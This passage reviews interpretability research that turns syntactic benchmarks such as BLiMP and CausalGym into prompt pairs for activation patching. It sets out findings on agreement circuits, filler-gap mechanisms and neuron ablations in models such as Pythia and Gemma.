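They also followed two tasks through the training of the 1-billion-parameter model. In one, *No athlete that loved the ministers has landed* should be followed by *any*, and the same prompt beginning with *The* should be followed by *some*. At step 1,000, swaps worked at the opening word in nearly all layers and at the last word. By step 2,000 they also worked at *has* in the middle layers, and by step 3,000 they worked at *that* too. In the finished model, information about the negation moves from *No* to *that*, then to *has*, and finally to *landed*, where the model makes its prediction.

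The other task contrasts *My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of*, which can end there, with a version that has *that* instead of *who* and still needs a word such as *him*. Here the main verb became part of the route only after step 10,000. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns in discrete stages, first moving information straight from the word that differs to the last word, and later passing it through words in between. DAS and the probe largely agreed on where swaps work best, so the doubts about DAS matter less for this result.

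Yao and colleagues adapted CausalGym's templates to track subject-verb agreement during training. Like SyntaxGym, they counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb after both prompts. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred the singular verb and so got almost no pairs right. Median accuracy across ten training runs of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model was 96.9% at step 2,000 of 143,000 and 91.7% at the end of training.

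The circuit kept changing long after the scores had stabilized. In the 1-billion-parameter model, two attention heads carried the subject's number early in training, and a different head did so later. Yao and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons at the subject that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for the choice of verb. This set shrank from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and 18 of those 21 were still in the set at the end. They describe the circuit as becoming sparser overall, but the set was back up to 41 neurons at step 50,000.

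### Where circuit studies get their agreement prompts

Subject-verb agreement has become a routine test case for methods of finding circuits. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) state in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that they adapted their agreement data from Finlayson and colleagues, who had extended the templates that Lakretz and colleagues wrote for an LSTM. Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov co-authored both *Sparse Feature Circuits* and the study by Finlayson and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differ only in the subject's number, as in *The teacher* and *The teachers*. The pairs cover four structures: simple agreement, agreement inside a relative clause, agreement across a relative clause, and agreement across a prepositional phrase.

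Marks and colleagues wanted units that are easier to interpret than neurons, so they trained sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set, plus an error term for whatever the sum misses. In Pythia-70M, the vectors have 512 numbers and each autoencoder had 32,768 features, 64 times as many.

Swapping so many features one at a time would take too long, so the researchers estimated the indirect effects. The simplest estimate multiplies two numbers:

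estimated effect = (value on *The teachers* − value on *The teacher*) × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the difference in log probability between *are* and *is* changes as the feature changes. Two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass are enough to estimate every feature's effect at once. The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the feature, so for the final experiments Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between the feature's two values.

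Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because an error term is a whole vector and can hold much more information than a neuron. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the error terms for the residual stream. They also excluded the first two layers from the test, because components there tend to respond to particular words. The number of neurons needed also depends on how neurons are defined, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer when they counted the neurons inside feedforward blocks.

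Marks and colleagues closely examined one circuit, for sentences such as *The athlete that the managers like*. They limited it to 86 features and error terms so that it was small enough to inspect, but these accounted for only 21% of the model's performance. Some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs directly. Others pass the number to the end of the relative clause, using features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. The circuit shared many features with the one for prepositional phrases and fewer with those for simple agreement and agreement inside the relative clause, which is consistent with the results of Finlayson and colleagues.

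By 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues called these data a "standard" benchmark and credited Marks and colleagues for them. That citation is two steps removed from the LSTM templates of 2019, so a citation list alone can understate how much a circuit study draws on earlier work on syntax. *RelP* (2025), which proposes another way to estimate the effects of swaps, also uses agreement in Pythia-70M as a test case, and Yao and colleagues used its method to rank their neurons.

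CausalGym's agreement pairs also supplied the English prompts for work on Google's Gemma 2B that looked for a mechanism common to English and Spanish. According to Graichen and colleagues, shifting the activations of Spanish prompts towards those of English ones switched the model's predicted verb between singular and plural.

### Clean and corrupted prompts from BLiMP

BLiMP can supply prompt pairs if someone writes the missing grammatical sentence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for one of the twelve tasks in *Beyond Patching*. Their clean prompt is *These students who loved the Borgias* and their corrupted prompt is *This student who loved the Borgias*. They had to change the determiner as well as the noun, because *these student* is ungrammatical.

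Both prompts are now grammatical, but two words in each mark the subject as singular or plural. If a researcher patches only the position of *students*, the word *These* still marks the subject as plural, and the measured effect may be too small. A researcher could also mistake a head that responds to *these* for one that responds to the subject. The templates of Marvin and Linzen avoid this because they use *the*, which is the same in singular and plural. Zhang and colleagues took a second and a third task from these templates. The second uses pairs such as *The song the ministers admire* and *The songs the ministers admire*, and the third uses simple prompts such as *The author* and *The authors*. In the second task they added up probabilities over about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verb forms, so the result does not depend on a few arbitrarily chosen verbs.

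Zhang and colleagues built these pairs to evaluate a method that ranks model components without using corrupted prompts. They object that corrupted prompts are laborious to write and that the circuit one finds depends on them. Their method instead ranks components by gradient patterns shared by five paraphrases of the same clean prompt. They still needed the pairs to test the rankings, which they did by swapping the top-ranked heads between clean and corrupted prompts. On the BLiMP prompts in GPT-2 small, the top ten heads in their ranking did better on this test than the top ten from three rival methods that use corrupted prompts to produce their rankings.

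They also tested whether different tasks rely on the same components. When they restricted the residual stream to directions associated with two components they had identified for agreement, the correct answer's lead in logits grew by 0.53, 0.62 and 0.80 on the three agreement tasks, but hardly changed on tasks about numbers and capital cities. This is some evidence that the two suites test the same mechanism despite their different wording. The lead also grew by 2.20 and 0.95 on two tasks that require choosing between *he* and *she*, so the components are not specific to verbs.

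### Filler-gap dependencies and polarity items

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, made fuller use of BLiMP by extending the scripts that generated its sentences to produce new prompt pairs for seven filler-gap constructions and eight contexts for polarity items. Linguists often explain all filler-gap constructions by the same principles, and Kumon and Yanaka wanted to know whether a model processes them with the same components. Here are three examples of each kind.

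| Construction | Prompt pair | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | *The man knows who / that the teacher liked* | full stop / *her* |
| Cleft | *It was the man / clear that the boss scared* | full stop / *him* |
| Topicalisation | *Actually, the kid the guest / the guest hated* | full stop / *them* |
| Conditional | *The host will sleep if / while the guest eats* | *any / some* |
| Scope of *only* | *Only / Even the boys have* | *any / some* |
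| Superlative | *This is the fastest / fast kid that had liked* | *any / some* |

The fillers vary from *who* to *the man*, so a head that responds only to the word *who* would not stand out in all seven constructions. For comparison, the researchers included a task about capital cities, in which the relevant words are about as far apart.

They changed CausalGym's measure because it does not suit polarity items. A negation makes *any* possible, but whether *some* can also occur is a separate matter, so the odds of *any* against *some* depend partly on an arbitrary choice of alternative. Kumon and Yanaka instead compare the probability of *any* in the two prompts. If L is the prompt that permits *any* and U the one that does not, and an arrow marks the prompt from which a component's activation comes, the score is

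ln [ P(*any* | L) / P(*any* | U) × P(*any* | U ← L) / P(*any* | L ← U) ]

Suppose *any* has a probability of 4% after L and 0.5% after U. Swapping one component in both directions changes these to 2% and 1%. The score is ln (8 × 1/2), or about 1.4. A complete swap would exchange the two probabilities and score ln (8 × 8), or about 4.2. Like BLiMP's two-prefix method, this measure compares the probability of one word after two beginnings, but it applies the comparison to patching. For the filler-gap pairs, this measure is equivalent to the one in CausalGym.

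In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same few attention heads mattered in all the filler-gap constructions, chiefly two in layer 7 and one in layer 9. These heads move information about the filler to the last word of the prompt, where feedforward blocks in later layers turn it into a prediction. The capital-city task had a different pattern, so distance alone cannot explain the similarity. But the filler-gap prompts nearly all end with *the*, a noun and a verb, which may explain part of the similarity. Yao and colleagues report that agreement in the same model depends mainly on a head in layer 13, so the filler-gap heads do not seem to handle syntax in general.

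Polarity items did not share a common set of attention heads across contexts. With *No* at the start of the sentence, information reached the last word in earlier layers than in other contexts, and conditionals and superlatives relied on different heads and feedforward blocks. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that polarity items depend on meaning as well as structure, and that the relevant meaning differs between, for example, *if* and *fastest*. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a shared mechanism for filler-gap dependencies. Amplifying the components that Kumon and Yanaka had found improved the models' accuracy on acceptability tests, the kind of test from which the prompts came.

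Kumon and Yanaka found that the effects of swaps grew steadily over the training of the Pythia model, whereas Arora and colleagues had described discrete stages. Both findings can hold, because an effect can grow steadily at one word while the route expands to include new words. Kumon and Yanaka also looked at only six points in training, too few to tell a gradual change from a sudden one between two of those points. They found that frequency affected how early the effects developed. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common in English text as pseudo-clefts, such as *Who the dancer is listening to is …*. The effects for embedded questions had nearly reached their final level by step 4,000, but those for pseudo-clefts were still below it at step 10,000.

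### Locating units with ungrammatical sentences

Researchers also use the suites without turning them into prompt pairs. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) kept BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences and used them to locate units in language models. They borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where researchers find the brain regions that process faces by comparing responses to faces with responses to other objects.

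The researchers gave seven models, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of each BLiMP paradigm. At the last token of every sentence, they recorded the absolute value of each activation in the residual stream. For each paradigm, they then selected the 1% of units whose absolute activations were most clearly larger for one group of sentences than for the other.

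To test whether the selection was reliable, the researchers split each paradigm's 1,000 pairs in half and repeated the selection on both halves. The two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the paradigm. When the researchers randomly labelled half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical", the overlap was only 1%, so the units were not just responding to the template or fluctuating more than other units.

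They then set the selected units to zero and tested each model on pairs they had not used for the selection. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points for Gemma to 0.8 for DeepSeek, so the evidence that these units matter is strong for some models and weak for others.

Units selected for subject-verb, determiner-noun and reflexive agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% with one another, but by only 6% to 8% with units for other phenomena. No unit was selected for all 67 paradigms. The most general one, in Gemma, was selected for 52.

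This method and patching can find different units. Patching *The authors* into *The author* reveals a unit that distinguishes plural from singular subjects. Suppose such a unit is strongly active after every plural subject and weakly active after every singular one. If the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences have the same proportion of plural subjects, the unit's average activation is the same in both groups, and comparing them will miss it. The comparison favours units that react after a wrong verb. These may help the model detect an error without helping it choose the verb, although the ablation results suggest that at least some of them affect sentence probabilities.

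### Test scores after an intervention

A suite can also be used only to measure damage to a model. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) chose which neurons to alter without using minimal pairs. A neuron in a feedforward block computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a non-linear function. Kong and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, and picked the 1% of neurons in each layer whose sums were distributed least like a bell curve. Whenever one of these neurons had a negative sum, they set it to zero.

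Accuracy dropped sharply on both BLiMP and the Marvin and Linzen suite, though less in Qwen than in the other two models. Doing the same to a random 1% of neurons had little effect. Any intervention that damages a model badly enough will harm its grammar, so the researchers also applied the same change to the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions. They added neurons until perplexity had risen as much as in the main experiment. This took 20% to 50% of the neurons in each layer, depending on the model, and grammatical accuracy remained largely intact.

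The pattern reversed on eight tests of science, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. Llama's error rate rose by about 4 points after the change to the selected 1% and by about 11 points after the change to the larger group. Only the truthfulness test showed the opposite. The two changes raised perplexity equally but affected grammar very differently, which supports Marvin and Linzen's original complaint that perplexity is a poor measure of grammar.

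The scores do not show what the selected neurons compute. The neurons might store whether a subject is singular or plural, mark the boundaries of phrases, or do something that many rules of grammar depend on. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to swap the neurons' activations between prompts that differ in one feature at a time.

Other studies have used BLiMP scores as an outcome without changing the model. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compares the scores with how well classifiers recover sentence structure from activations, and reports that the classifiers' success does not explain the scores.

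### Token length and rules without a next word

Researchers can convert only part of a syntactic suite, partly because patching needs a counterpart for every token position. Zhang and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt must match the clean one in length and in how it divides into tokens, or the difference between their activations will reflect more than the feature under study. Yao and colleagues met this condition by keeping only single-token nouns and verbs, which favours short, common words. Arora and colleagues allowed longer words and aligned the prompts at the last token of each region. The earlier tokens of a long word then have no counterpart, and all later words are in different positions in the two prompts. Pairs in which one prompt has extra words, such as *who was* in the garden-path example, are even harder to align.

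The other obstacle is that a prompt pair tests a rule through a choice between two next words. This works for agreement, because the rule is about the form of the next word. In *I know what the uncle grabbed*, the full stop is meant to show that the object position is empty, but *yesterday* could equally come next. After *The infant brought the sandwich from the kitchen*, the word *by* is less likely than a full stop but not ungrammatical, since *by himself* could follow. Some of CausalGym's tasks therefore measure how likely a word is under the model rather than whether it is grammatical.

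Converting a suite to prompt pairs can also remove a control. SyntaxGym's garden-path suites include sentences with an unambiguous verb form, to check whether *who was* makes the critical word more predictable even without ambiguity. The pair about the infant has only the ambiguous verb, so a successful swap may reflect that effect as well as how the model resolves the ambiguity.

Some rules have no obvious prompt pair. English allows *Which bikes is John fixing?* but not *Which is John fixing bikes?*, and the error lies in the structure of the whole question. None of CausalGym's 29 tasks covers island constraints like this one, which have been among the hardest parts of BLiMP since 2019. Graichen and colleagues note that BLiMP itself favours rules that are easy to express as minimal pairs, and converting it into prompts narrows the range of rules further.

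Researchers don't need two candidate words if they measure how much a swap changes the probabilities of all possible next words. One of the rival methods that Zhang and colleagues tested does this. But this measure doesn't distinguish components that make the right word more probable from those that make it less probable, and it still covers only the next word.
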